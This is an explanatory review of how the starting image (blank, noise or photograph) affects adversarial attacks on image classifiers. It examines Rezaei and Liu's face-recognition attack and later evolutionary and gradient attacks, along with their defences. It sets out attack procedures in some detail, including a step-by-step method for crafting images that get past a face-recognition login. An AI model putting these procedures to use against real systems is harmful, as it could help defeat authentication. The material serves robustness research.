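# How the starting image affects adversarial attacks on image classifiers

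## What is a starting image, and what does an attack do with it?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one class from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "toaster". An adversarial attack is a procedure for producing a picture that the classifier mislabels. Such a picture is called an adversarial example, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines as an input designed specifically to force a machine learning system into an error. Some researchers run attacks to learn what a hostile user could do. Others use them to test the worst case, since random testing can easily miss a failure that occurs one time in a billion.

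Most attacks take an image, change it slightly, check the effect on the classifier and repeat. The image they begin with is the starting image, which papers also call the seed or the initial image. It can be a photograph, random noise or a plain black rectangle. How much the choice matters depends on what the attack does with the image afterwards, which varies considerably between attacks.

### From pixels to a label

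A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A grey image has one number per pixel, and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size, therefore has 150,528 numbers. Ordinary image files store each one as a whole number from 0 to 255. Many papers rescale this to the range from 0 to 1, so "8/255" in one paper and "8" in another can mean the same amount.

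The network passes these numbers through its layers and ends with one score for each class. These scores are the logits, and they can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits z into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The value pᵢ is the classifier's confidence in class i, and the label is the class with the highest confidence. Suppose a three-class classifier gives a photograph logits of 5 for "tabby cat", 2 for "toaster" and 1 for "bus". Softmax converts these to confidences of about 94%, 5% and 2%. If an attacker raises the toaster logit to 10 without changing the others, the confidence in "toaster" becomes 99.3%.

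Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, note that people treat these outputs as probabilities. This is a convention, and the outputs add up to 1 whatever the picture is. A classifier with only these three classes cannot return "none of these", so it also labels a black rectangle or an image of noise. An attack can therefore start from either one.

### What counts as success, and what the attacker can see

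If the starting image is a photograph of a tabby cat that the classifier labels correctly, an untargeted attack succeeds when the altered picture gets any other label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the picture gets a specific wrong label that the attacker chose in advance, such as "toaster". This criterion is stricter, and how hard it is to meet depends on the target. Carlini and Wagner distinguish between picking the wrong class at random, reporting the result for the easiest class and reporting the result for the hardest.

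An attack that starts from noise and uses no photograph has no correct label to move away from, so it needs another definition of success. It can aim for a target class, and it can also set a confidence threshold. *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* (Rezaei and Liu, 2019), for example, counts the images that trigger any of the classifier's classes with 95% or 99% confidence.

Attackers also differ in how much they know. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses "white-box" for attacks with full knowledge of the system and "black-box" for attacks with little or none, where the attacker can at most submit images, called queries, and read the output. The output includes confidences or logits in a score-based attack, but only the predicted class in a decision-based, or label-only, attack. Real services often fall in between. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of black-box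 attacks, has a separate category for interfaces that return confidences for only the few most likely classes.

### The search loop

At each level of access the attack runs some version of the same loop: propose a change, test it, keep it or reject it.

An attacker with full access to the classifier can calculate a good proposal. The attacker first picks a loss function, which measures, as a single number, how far the classifier's output is from some desired output. The gradient of the loss then gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss and how steeply. Backpropagation, the same calculation used to train neural networks, computes all 150,528 of these slopes in one pass. Because the proposals are well informed, a typical gradient attack takes every step without checking it first. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues,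 2021) sets out a generic attack loop that makes its selection at the end, returning the best image from the whole path.

An attacker who sees only the classifier's scores can try random changes to the image and keep the ones that help. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) changes a square patch of the image at a random position and queries the classifier. In the untargeted case, its loss is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. The algorithm keeps the patch if it lowers the loss, and otherwise discards it and tries another. The label has changed once the loss falls below zero. Other score-based attacks use their queries to estimate the gradient and then follow it.

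An attacker who sees only labels gets much poorer feedback. A small change to the cat photograph will usually leave the label at "tabby cat", so the attacker cannot tell whether the change helped. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) addresses this with the Boundary Attack, which starts from an image that already has a label the attacker wants. The attack proposes a random change that brings this image slightly closer to the cat photograph, and keeps the change only if the image keeps that label.

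Some writers use "search-based" only for attacks that rely on a model's scores or labels, without access to its internals. Suya and colleagues use "random search-based" for attacks of this kind that also don't estimate gradients. The broader sense of "search-based", which includes gradient attacks, is more useful for discussing starting images because gradient attacks also change an image step by step from a starting point.

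### Distance and budget

Many attacks must produce a picture that stays close to a particular photograph, called the source image, so that a person would still see the same object, such as a cat. Carlini and Wagner describe three common ways to measure this closeness. The L0 distance counts the pixels that changed. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value.

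The L0, L2 and L∞ distances can differ greatly for the same change to an image. If an attacker turns one pixel of a grey 224 × 224 photograph from black to white, the L0 distance is 1 and the L2 and L∞ distances are both 255. If the attacker brightens every pixel by 8, the L0 distance is 50,176, the L2 distance is 1,792 and the L∞ distance is 8. Carlini and Wagner say that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly.

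The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest distance the attacker may move the image. Under L∞, a budget of 8 lets the attacker raise or lower each pixel value by up to 8. Without a distance limit, the attacker only has to keep pixel values between 0 and 255.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard example of an attack with a budget is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Its forerunner is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced: take the sign of the gradient at every pixel value and move the value by the full ε in that direction, in a single step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for repeating smaller steps and correcting the image after each one. PGD has lasted well: *Adversarial Robustness of Vision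 in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack for testing defences. For an untargeted attack the update is

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ, y)) )

Here xₖ is the image after k steps, y is the correct label, L is the loss for that label, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the pixels and α is the step size. The attack raises the loss, which makes the correct label less likely. For a targeted attack, y is the target class and the plus sign becomes a minus, because the attacker wants a low loss for "toaster".

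The symbol Π stands for projection, which *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) defines as a move to the nearest permitted point. Under L∞, this means clipping each pixel value so that it differs from its value in the source image by no more than the budget. If the source value is 120 and the budget is 8, the value must stay between 112 and 128. With a step size of 2, four upward steps from 120 take it to 128. A fifth would take it to 130, so the projection returns it to 128.

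This update involves two images. The loop begins at the starting image, x₀. The source image, x, does not appear in the formula as written, but it determines the region that Π enforces. The two images do not have to be the same, and some attacks have no source image.

### Four roles for a starting image

Keep the cat photograph and the target class "toaster". A starting image can enter the attack in four ways.

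In an attack without a distance limit, the starting image is only the first point of the search. The attacker might begin from the cat, from noise or from a black rectangle, and the finished image need not resemble the starting image as long as the classifier labels it "toaster". Rezaei and Liu, who compare several kinds of start on face recognition, use this type of attack. Their algorithm takes an initial image as an input, but their loss depends only on the activity inside the network, so nothing keeps the result close to that image. PGD becomes an attack of this type when ε grows without bound. Pintor and colleagues point out that the permitted region then contains examples of every class, including images of real toasters, so a solution certainly exists. The search may still fail to reach one from a given start.

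If an attacker with a budget of 8 begins from the cat photograph itself, the photograph is both the starting image and the source image, which is the centre of the region where the result must stay. Replacing it with another picture therefore changes the region as well as the first point. If the replacement is a black rectangle, the attacker has to find a picture that the classifier labels "toaster" among images that are all almost black. This may be easier or harder than finding one among near-copies of the cat, or it may be impossible.

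An attacker can also keep the cat as the source image but start from a slightly altered copy of it. In *Torchattacks* (2020), a software library of attacks, the optional random start for PGD is x₀ = x + U(−ε, ε), which adds to each pixel value a random number between −ε and ε, with every value in that range equally likely. Square Attack's L∞ version starts by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide, which shift each colour channel up or down by ε. Changing the starting point changes the attack's route through the permitted region but not the region itself, so testers often repeat the attack from several random points.

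The remaining role is found mainly in label-only attacks, where the attacker starts with an image that the classifier already labels "toaster", such as a photograph of a toaster, and gradually moves it towards the cat. The final picture should look like the cat but still be labelled "toaster". Each round of the Boundary Attack tries a random sideways move that keeps the distance to the cat roughly constant, then a small move towards it. *CGBA* (2023) describes another common opening, a binary search along the line between the two pictures. The attacker blends them half and half and queries the classifier. If the label is still "toaster", the next blend contains more of the cat; otherwise, it contains less. An untargeted attack can use any wrong label, so Brendel and colleagues start from random noise and discard any sample that the classifier labels correctly. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*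 (2019) follows the same conventions for targeted and untargeted attacks.

The type of picture does not determine its role. The same photograph of a toaster could be a free first point in one attack and the far end of a walk towards the cat in another. Papers also use inconsistent terms. Suya and colleagues call the photograph that the attack perturbs the "seed image", while Carlini and Wagner label it the "starting image" in a figure. Brendel and colleagues sometimes call the photograph that their attack moves towards the "target image", although it belongs to the class the attacker is trying to escape.

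### Blank, noise and photographic starts

A blank image has the same value at every pixel. It can be black (0), white (255) or a grey in between. An attack can only raise pixel values from black, but it can raise or lower them from mid-grey. A similar starting image is the average of a whole training set. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) describes a gradient search that begins at the mean of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a little random noise added to break the symmetry.

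A noise image has random pixel values, and its description needs to include their distribution. In uniform noise, every value from 0 to 255 is equally likely. Gaussian noise has values that cluster around a central value, so if the spread is small, the image looks like a slightly grainy blank image.

Photographs vary the most as starting images. A photograph may show an object from the target class, an object from another of the classifier's classes, or something the classifier has no class for.

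### What a different start can change

The most obvious outcome is the final success rate, the share of attempts that end with the classification the attacker wants. For attacks with a fixed budget, *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the share of test images for which the attack finds an adversarial version within distance ε. A success rate means little unless it is reported with the target, the budget and any confidence threshold.

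The starting image can also change the attack's speed, measured in steps or queries. Cinà and colleagues count each forward pass, which computes the classifier's output, and each backward pass, which computes the gradient, as one query, so a single step takes two queries in some attacks and more if it includes extra subroutines.

Some attacks have no fixed budget and look for the smallest perturbation that works. Researchers often report the median size of these perturbations, which is the budget at which half of the attacks would succeed.

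Speed and success are easy to confuse. An experimenter who stops every search after 1,000 steps will record a start that needs 1,500 as a failure rather than as slow. The most useful measure also depends on the role of the starting image. If the attack has no distance limit, the size of the change hardly matters, because the result doesn't have to resemble the starting image. If the limit is fixed, the size of the change is capped and the success rate is the main measure. A label-only attack that starts from a picture of a toaster already has the wanted label, so the useful measure is how close the picture is to the cat after a given number of queries.

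## What happened when blank, random and face images were compared directly?

The most direct evidence comes from a small experiment in the appendix to Rezaei and Liu's paper. They attacked one face-recognition classifier starting from a blank image, random input and a photograph of a face. More than 97% of the crafted images succeeded from each start, and they concluded that the choice of start has a negligible effect. Their attack has no distance limit, so the search could move arbitrarily far from the starting image.

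### A public network with a new last layer

Training an image network from scratch takes many pictures and a lot of computing. Developers often avoid this through transfer learning. They download a network that someone else trained on a similar task, replace its last layer and train the new layer on a much smaller set of their own pictures. The part they keep, called the feature extractor, converts a picture into a list of numbers called the activation vector. The new last layer converts this vector into one logit per class.

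Rezaei and Liu used VGG Face, a public network that recognises 2,622 people. Its feature extractor outputs an activation vector with 4,096 entries. They kept the feature extractor fixed and trained a new last layer on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of face photographs. They drew their classes from the 20 people with the most photographs, from George W. Bush with 530 to Alejandro Toledo with 39.

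The imagined attacker wants to get past a login that uses face recognition. Anyone can download VGG Face, so the attacker can compute gradients through the feature extractor. The attacker doesn't know the new last layer, its training photographs, the names of the enrolled people or the confidence scores, and learns only whether the login accepts an image.

Earlier attacks on transfer learning assumed that the attacker had more information. *Model Inversion Attack against Transfer Learning* (2022) describes one that alters a source photograph until the model's internal representation of it at a chosen layer matches that of a photograph from the target class. An attacker who has no photograph of anyone enrolled can't use this method, and Rezaei and Liu point out that an attacker who has one could simply submit it.

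### One neuron at a time

A photograph of a real face activates many of the 4,096 neurons. For each class, the last layer multiplies every activation by a weight and adds up the results, so one very large activation can have the same effect as a pattern of ordinary ones.

Suppose neuron i has a weight of 0.05 for person A and 0.03 for person B, and every other neuron has an activation of zero. If neuron i has an activation of 10, A's logit is ahead by 0.2, which gives A a confidence of 55% in a two-person classifier. The lead grows to 2 at an activation of 100, for a confidence of 88%, and to 6 at an activation of 300, for a confidence of 99.8%. The attacker can't see the weights, so can't predict which person a given neuron will favor, but can try the neurons in turn.

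The algorithm has four steps:

1. Pick a neuron i and write down the wanted activation vector Y, with 1,000 for neuron i and 0 for the other 4,095.
2. Load the starting image.
3. Compute the loss and its gradient with respect to the pixels, then change the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Repeat this K times.
4. Submit the result to the real classifier. If it fails to get in, go back to step 1 with the next neuron.

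The attack reloads the starting image for every neuron, so a bad choice would hurt every search and not just the first. The loss in step 3 is

L = γ (F(x)ᵢ − Yᵢ)² + β Σₗ≠ᵢ relu(F(x)ₗ − Yₗ)²

where F(x) is the activation vector of the current image x, and relu(v) equals v if v is positive and 0 otherwise. The first term measures how far neuron i is from 1,000. The second adds a penalty for every other neuron that is above zero.

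Rezaei and Liu's version of squared error lets the search ignore any other neuron that is already negative, because the network applies a relu after this layer that turns negative values into zero. An ordinary squared error would also penalise those neurons for being below zero, which Rezaei and Liu found "very inefficient".

The experiments set γ to 1 and β to 0.01, which lets the first term of the loss dominate. If the starting image left neuron i at 0 and all the others at 10, the first term would be 1,000,000 and the second 4,095. The early steps would almost entirely go toward raising neuron i, largely regardless of the features already in the starting image. The step constant was 0.1, and each image was run for K = 50,000 steps.

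### How well the attack works from a blank image

One of Rezaei and Liu's two measures is "effectiveness", the share of crafted images that the classifier matches to any enrolled person at the 95% or 99% confidence threshold.

The other measure is NABAC, the number of attempts to break all classes. This is the average number of crafted images the attacker has to submit to the finished classifier before it has identified every enrolled person at least once with more than 99% confidence. NABAC doesn't count the gradient steps used to craft each image, so it doesn't measure how fast the search runs.

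All the main experiments started from a blank image. Rezaei and Liu tested classifiers trained on five people with equal numbers of photographs, retraining and attacking the model 50 times with a random choice of people each time. Effectiveness averaged 91.68% at the 95% threshold and 87.82% at the 99% threshold, with a NABAC of 48.25. Random photographs of faces gave a baseline of 12.60%, so most of the attack's success came from crafting the images.

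More classes made the attack harder. With 20 people, effectiveness at 99% confidence was 79.16% and NABAC was 413, although these figures come from a single retrained model. When all the spare photographs of the 20 people were added to the training set, so that some people had more than others, effectiveness rose to 82.93% but NABAC jumped to 2,836. The last layer learns slightly larger weights for people with more photographs, so the model readily classifies crafted images as those people and seldom as the person with the fewest.

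### The three starts side by side

Rezaei and Liu retrained one model on photographs of five randomly chosen people. It classified 99.38% of its test photographs correctly. They then attacked this model once from each starting image.

| Starting image | NABAC | Effectiveness at 95% confidence | Effectiveness at 99% confidence | Failures at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 18 | 98.37% | 98.37% | 1.63% |
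| Random | 19 | 98.37% | 97.22% | 2.78% |
| Face | 18 | 99.83% | 99.19% | 0.81% |

The face start did best at both thresholds. Rezaei and Liu acknowledge this, calling the improvement marginal and the impact negligible.

The NABAC column supports them, mainly because it is too coarse to show much. If each crafted image triggered one of the five people at random, with equal chances, an attacker would need 11.4 images on average to trigger all five, with a standard deviation of about 5 across attempts. The difference between 18 and 19 is much smaller than that.

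The differences in effectiveness are harder to dismiss. At 99% confidence, searches from random input failed about 3.4 times as often as searches from a face. At 95%, they failed nearly 10 times as often (1.63% versus 0.17%). When both rates are this low, a few more or fewer failures would change the ratio a lot, so its reliability depends on the number of images tested.

### Could the gap be chance?

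The table doesn't include the number of crafted images. The most there could have been is 4,096 per start, one for each neuron, and a shorter run is possible. The standard error of the gap between two success rates p₁ and p₂, each from n images, is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

As a rough rule, a gap of less than two standard errors could easily be chance. The next table applies the formula to the results at 99% confidence for two illustrative sizes, a full run of 4,096 images and an arbitrary shorter run of 600. The actual number of images must be different, because no whole number of successes out of 600 or 4,096 rounds to 98.37%.

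| Gap at 99% confidence | Size in percentage points | Standard error with 600 images | Standard error with 4,096 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face over random | 1.97 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Blank over random | 1.15 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| Face over blank | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.24 |

With 600 images, the face and random starts differ by 2.6 standard errors, which is probably not due to chance, but neither gap involving the blank image is clearly more than chance. With 4,096 images, all three gaps exceed three standard errors, and the gap between face and random is 6.7.

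The formula treats the two sets of images as unrelated, but they are partly related because the searches target the same neurons. If a neuron has no strong link to any of the five people, the search for it will tend to fail from every starting image. Shared failures would make the true standard error smaller than the formula gives. A list of the neurons that failed from each starting image would show how often this happened.

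On this one model, starting from a face probably did have a real advantage over starting from random input, but hardly anyone would notice it. An attacker needs 1.03 attempts on average to get the model to recognize someone when starting from random input, and 1.01 when starting from a face. Starting from a face prevents about one failure in every 51 images.

The choice of people to enrol made a much bigger difference than the choice between a face and a random start. Across the 50 retrained five-person models, effectiveness at 99% confidence was 87.82% plus or minus 6.98 percentage points, a spread more than three times the gap between those two starts. The spread doesn't explain that gap, because all three starts were tested on the same model. However, it is unclear whether the face would keep its lead on other models. Finding out would have required attacking all 50 from each start.

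"Negligible" is therefore a fair description of the practical effect on this attack, although the experiment did find a small effect.

### An unusually easy model

The model in the comparison was easier to attack than most. Its lowest score, 97.22% from random input, is 9.4 points above the average for five-person models, or about 1.3 standard deviations if the plus-or-minus figure is a standard deviation. Its NABAC of 18 or 19 is also well below the average of 48.25.

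When the worst starting image already succeeds 97% of the time, the best can beat it by at most 3 percentage points. The choice might matter more on a model where the blank image succeeds only 80% of the time, or it might still make no difference because the attack fails on the same neurons from every start. Running one attack per start on one easily attacked model can't distinguish between these possibilities.

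The criterion for success was also lenient, since an attacker could be accepted as any of the five people. The appendix doesn't compare starting images for an attacker who needs to be accepted as one particular person.

The comparison also doesn't show whether some starting images work faster than others. Each image had 50,000 steps, so a start that needed twice as many steps as another would often still succeed, and the table would show no difference. The results at the two confidence thresholds give a small hint of an effect. The blank start was equally effective at both, so every image that reached 95% confidence also reached 99%. From random input, 1.15% of the images ended up between the two. Those searches may have been slower, or they may equally have got stuck, and only a record of the loss at each step could show which.

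Rezaei and Liu have evidence from another task that a blank start can work quickly. They ran the attack on a speech-recognition network for 70 steps, starting from a blank (all-zero) input. With five classes, 98.21% of the crafted inputs reached 99% confidence. They tried no other start there, and the network was much smaller than VGG Face, so the result is little evidence of how the three image starts would rank on speed.

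### Which blank, which noise, which face?

Rezaei and Liu's blank image had "all pixel set to one", which is pure white if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but visually indistinguishable from black if they run from 0 to 255. They tested only this one kind of blank, with no mid-grey for comparison.

The paper calls the noise image "random input" and doesn't name its distribution. Uniform noise over the full pixel range looks very different from faint Gaussian noise around grey, and the result may hold for only one of them.

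It is also a little unclear whether the face searches used one photograph or several, because the text describes "random images of celebrities" while the table has "a face image". If every search in that row began from the same photograph, its small lead could be due to that photograph and not to faces in general. All the photographs also showed faces, which VGG Face was trained on. The experiment had no starts from other photographs, such as a bus or a forest, which would help to show whether photographs in general make better starts than blanks and noise or whether faces make better starts for a face network.

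### What stopped the attack

Rezaei and Liu also tried several defences, and what worked helps to explain why the starting image mattered so little.

They first added a "reject" class to the classifier and trained it on faces of people outside the target classes. More reject photographs made the attack less effective but also made the classifier less accurate. Where the attack was least effective, 41.40% of the crafted images still succeeded, and accuracy had fallen to 87.72%. Adding more new layers between the feature extractor and the output helped even less. With three new layers instead of one, effectiveness at 99% confidence fell from 87.82% to 85.67%, although NABAC rose from 48.25 to 257.26 because some people's classes became harder to trigger.

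The extreme value machine, a classifier designed for inputs that may belong to no known class, stopped every crafted image. It fits a distribution to the activation vectors of the training photographs. An ordinary last layer instead takes a weighted sum of the activations and applies softmax, which can give high confidence far from the training data. A crafted image has one very large activation and almost no others, so its vector lies far from that of any real face. However, accuracy with the extreme value machine was 95.60%, lower than with softmax, and the system accepted 7.38% of random faces as enrolled people.

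The extreme value machine works on the activation vector, and the loss drives that vector towards the same shape from every starting image. The machine should therefore rate a crafted image as equally abnormal whether it began as a celebrity's face or a blank. This is an inference from how the attack works, because Rezaei and Liu don't break the results down by starting image.

### Later uses of the attack

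No published study appears to have replicated the three-way comparison. Other researchers have reused or adapted the attack, but they start from photographs and limit how much the attack can change them, so the starting image plays a different role.

The closest reuse of the attack is in *Renofeation*, where Chin, Zhang and Marculescu (2020) tested whether it also works when developers retrain the whole network and not just the last layer. They aimed for the same kind of activation vector, with 1,000 for one neuron and zero for the rest, but always chose the first neuron and used plain squared distance instead of the modified loss. Each search started from a photograph and ran for 40 steps of projected gradient descent. Each pixel value could change by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 102 on a scale from 0 to 255. This is far more than the budget of 8 in the earlier examples, and people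 would easily see the change.

Chin and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the classifier labelled the original photograph correctly and the altered one incorrectly, at any confidence. On ResNet-18, a common image network, with only the last layer retrained, success rates ranged from 86.40% for flower photographs to 96.47% for birds. So the attack also works from ordinary photographs of many subjects, on a different network and when run by a different group. These rates aren't directly comparable with Rezaei and Liu's, because Chin and colleagues accepted any wrong label and limited the size of the alteration. They didn't test blank or noise starts.

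Chin and colleagues' results also qualify one of Rezaei and Liu's claims. In the VGG Face experiments, retraining more of the borrowed layers made the attack less effective but did not stop it, and Rezaei and Liu concluded that retraining could not serve as a defence. When Chin and colleagues retrained the whole of ResNet-18, the attack's success rate dropped only to 89.36% for dogs but to 14.07% for flowers. The attack did worse the further the retrained network had moved from the public one. On networks the team trained from scratch, its success rate was between 3.00% and 6.73%. The two-point difference between a face and random input is very small compared with these differences.

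*Headless Horseman* (2020) describes a related attack that perturbs given images using only the public feature extractor, with no knowledge of the new dataset or its labels. *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* (Bai, Tian and colleagues, 2025) applies the single-neuron idea to classifiers of satellite and aerial pictures. Its basic version picks one neuron at random and raises its activation, without the penalty on the other neurons. It averages the loss over batches of photographs to find one small perturbation that works on many of them, rather than crafting a separate image for each neuron. The search starts from the unaltered photographs, with a perturbation of zero, and must stay within a fixed distance of them.

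## Do other attacks without a distance limit also succeed from any start?

Other attacks without a distance limit usually succeed from any start, provided the attacker has gradients or enough queries. Researchers have turned uniform noise, Gaussian noise, black images and a nearly blank average of many photographs into images that classifiers assign to a chosen class, often with more than 99% confidence. Most of these experiments used only one kind of start, so they show that a particular start can work but not that it works as well as another. The exception is *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025), which compared different starts and found that a black start did best and a noise start did worst.

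### Evolving images from noise

The best-known attempt to start from noise had mixed results. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) looked for "fooling images", which people can't recognise but a classifier labels with high confidence. Their main search used the classifier's confidences but no gradients.

The search algorithm, MAP-Elites, imitates evolution. For each class, it stores the image that has received the classifier's highest confidence for that class so far. It repeatedly picks a stored image, makes a copy with random changes (a mutation) and submits the copy to the classifier. The copy replaces the stored image for every class in which it scores higher. A mutated copy of the "toaster" image can therefore become the new "lion" image, so the search for a lion doesn't have to continue from the noise image where it began.

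In the first version of the attack, each image was a list of pixel values that started as uniform noise between 0 and 255. This worked quickly on MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. In fewer than 50 generations, each run produced images that LeNet, a small digit classifier, labelled as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence. The images looked nothing like handwritten digits.

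Nguyen and colleagues had much less success on ImageNet, where they attacked AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the classes was only 21.59%, although 45 classes had an image with at least 99% confidence.

The mutation schedule may have limited this search. Each of the 196,608 numbers in a 256 × 256 colour image had a 10% chance of changing in the first mutations, and this chance halved every 1,000 generations. A mutation therefore changed about 19,700 numbers at the beginning but fewer than one, on average, after generation 15,000, so the last quarter of the run could hardly have improved anything.

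Nguyen and colleagues then evolved a small neural network instead of a list of pixel values. This network, called a compositional pattern-producing network, takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Changing one connection can redraw the whole picture, which tends to produce stripes, symmetry and repeated shapes. After 5,000 generations, AlexNet's median confidence in the evolved images reached 88.11%, close to its median of 86.7% for real photographs it labelled correctly.

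Their gradient ascent started from the ImageNet mean image with noise added, and reached 99.99% confidence on AlexNet for the 20 example classes they showed. The resulting images were still mostly unrecognisable. The noise had a standard deviation of only 1 on the 0 to 255 scale, but different draws of it produced different final images.

AlexNet's confidence ranged from 21.59% to 99.99% depending on the search. The pattern networks began as simple patterns and gradient ascent began near the mean image, but these searches also changed the representation or the optimiser, so the low figure doesn't show that noise is a bad start.

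### The same noise with more queries

Gupta and colleagues provide better evidence on whether noise was the problem. They reran both evolutionary searches on AlexNet, on ResNet-50 (a deeper version of the ResNet-18 that Chin and colleagues attacked) and on ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes a picture as a grid of patches. With the original settings, their AlexNet results were close to the old ones. They then raised the population from 400 to 1,000 images and ran both searches for 50,000 generations, or 50,000 queries per target class.

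The table gives the median confidence across all 1,000 target classes. Its last row is their own attack, which starts from black.

| Search | Starting image | Queries per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved pixels | Noise | 8,000 | 25.89% | 28.67% | 95.08% |
| Evolved pixels | Noise | 50,000 | 99.91% | 79.51% | 99.49% |
| Evolved patterns | Simple patterns | 2,000 | 90.81% | 51.62% | 79.48% |
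| Evolved patterns | Simple patterns | 50,000 | 99.15% | 81.82% | 92.41% |
| SPOOF | Black | 50,000 | 96.85% | 98.02% | 99.61% |

On AlexNet, the search from noise went from 25.89% to 99.91% with the same start and representation, so starting from noise had at most slowed the search. The advantage of the pattern networks also mostly disappeared once both searches had 50,000 queries per class. Pixels then did slightly better on AlexNet, slightly worse on ResNet-50 and clearly better on ViT-B/16. The image representation therefore matters much less in a long search from noise than in a short one, where it can decide the outcome.

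Confidence also depended on the classifier. The median reached 95.08% on ViT-B/16 after 8,000 queries per class, but was still below 80% on ResNet-50 after 50,000.

The attack also looks weaker when measured by confidence than by success rate. Gupta and colleagues define success rate as the share of target classes for which the attack fools the model within its query budget, apparently without requiring a minimum confidence. By this measure, the short search from noise succeeded for 65.40% of classes on AlexNet and 81.34% on ResNet-50, while the long search succeeded for 99.14% and 96.44%. On ViT-B/16, both succeeded for every class. An attacker who only needs the model to output the target label can therefore stop much earlier than one who needs it to be nearly certain.

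### Black, white and noise starts in one search

SPOOF, the attack that Gupta and colleagues designed, is simpler than evolution. It works on one image per target class:

1. Start from a black image.
2. Pick a random pixel and one of its three colour channels.
3. Set that value to a random number between 0 and 1, where 1 is full brightness.
4. Query the classifier, and keep the change if the confidence in the target class has risen.
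5. Go back to step 2 until the 50,000 queries run out.

The finished images were still almost entirely black. The attack had changed 2.35% of the pixels on AlexNet, 1.25% on ResNet-50 and 3.62% on ViT-B/16. It succeeded for 89.12% of the target classes on AlexNet, 96.04% on ResNet-50 and 100% on ViT-B/16.

SPOOF's median confidence on AlexNet was 96.85%, but its mean was 75.42% because the search never reached high confidence for a minority of classes. Evolution from noise succeeded for more of AlexNet's classes with the same number of queries, while SPOOF reached higher confidence on ResNet-50. The two attacks search differently, so these results don't show whether black or noise is the better starting image.

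Gupta and colleagues therefore also ran SPOOF itself from white images and from images of random pixels. Black gave the best results, white was a little slower and random pixels were worst. They show this in a graph of confidence against queries, without a table of final figures, so it is stronger evidence for the order than for the size of the gaps. The result agrees with Rezaei and Liu's experiment, where random input had the lowest success rate of the three starts at 99% confidence.

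ResNet-50 accounted for most of the resistance to noise starts, while ViT-B/16 was the easiest network to fool from noise. Gupta and colleagues write in one passage that ResNet-50 strongly resisted black starts, but this conflicts with their main results, where its median confidence from black starts was 98.02%. They probably meant noise starts.

The query budget may explain part of the order. An input image for these networks has 150,528 numbers, and SPOOF changes at most one per query, so at least two thirds of the starting image is unchanged after 50,000 queries. Although SPOOF has no distance limit, in practice it can't get far from the starting image. A gradient attack can change every number at each step. The order that Gupta and colleagues found may therefore not hold for gradient attacks, or for SPOOF with a much larger budget.

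A blank start doesn't guarantee success either. In *Are DNNs fooled by extremely unrecognizable images?*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2020) used another evolutionary method to alter a few pixels of single-colour images. Gupta and colleagues report that this worked for chosen targets on smaller datasets but failed on ImageNet. SPOOF also starts from a blank image and succeeds on ImageNet, though it changes more pixels.

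### When the classifier has seen fooling images

When started from noise, the attack failed most clearly after retraining. Gupta and colleagues added a "fooling image" class to each network, retrained its last layer using 12,000 images the attack had produced, and ran the attack again.

On ResNet-50, the long evolutionary search from noise reached a median confidence of 2.60%, down from 79.51%, and succeeded for 35.40% of classes. SPOOF, starting from black, still reached 99.72% and succeeded for 94.15%. The comparison favours SPOOF, which had 150,000 queries per class this time, three times as many as the search from noise. The two searches also differ in method, and either difference could explain the gap.

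Retraining had little effect on the other two networks. The search from noise still reached 99.72% on AlexNet and 99.95% on ViT-B/16. So noise can be a poor start for a particular network and search, but a "fooling image" class doesn't generally stop attacks that start from noise.

None of the three networks is a current model, since AlexNet dates from 2012 and the newest, ViT-B/16, from 2020. ViT-B/16 was also the easiest to fool, so these results give no reason to expect newer classifiers to resist attacks from unusual starts.

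### One gradient step from noise

An attacker who can use the classifier's gradients may need to search very little. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a maxout network, a type of neural network common at the time. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

They first gave the network 1,000 images of Gaussian noise without attacking them. The network assigned more than 50% confidence to some class for 93.4% of the images, so an attacker who will accept any class rarely needs to alter the noise. Getting a specific class is harder because the labels were very uneven. The network called about half of these high-confidence images frogs and none of them airplanes, automobiles, horses, ships or trucks.

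To reach a chosen class i, Goodfellow and colleagues drew a noise image x and took one step along the gradient of the confidence in that class:

x′ = x + ε ∇ₓ p(y = i | x)

Here ε sets the length of the step and doesn't limit the distance from a source image. This single step succeeded 75.3% of the time on average across the ten classes. The rate was 100% for frogs and trucks but 24.7% for airplanes, the hardest class.

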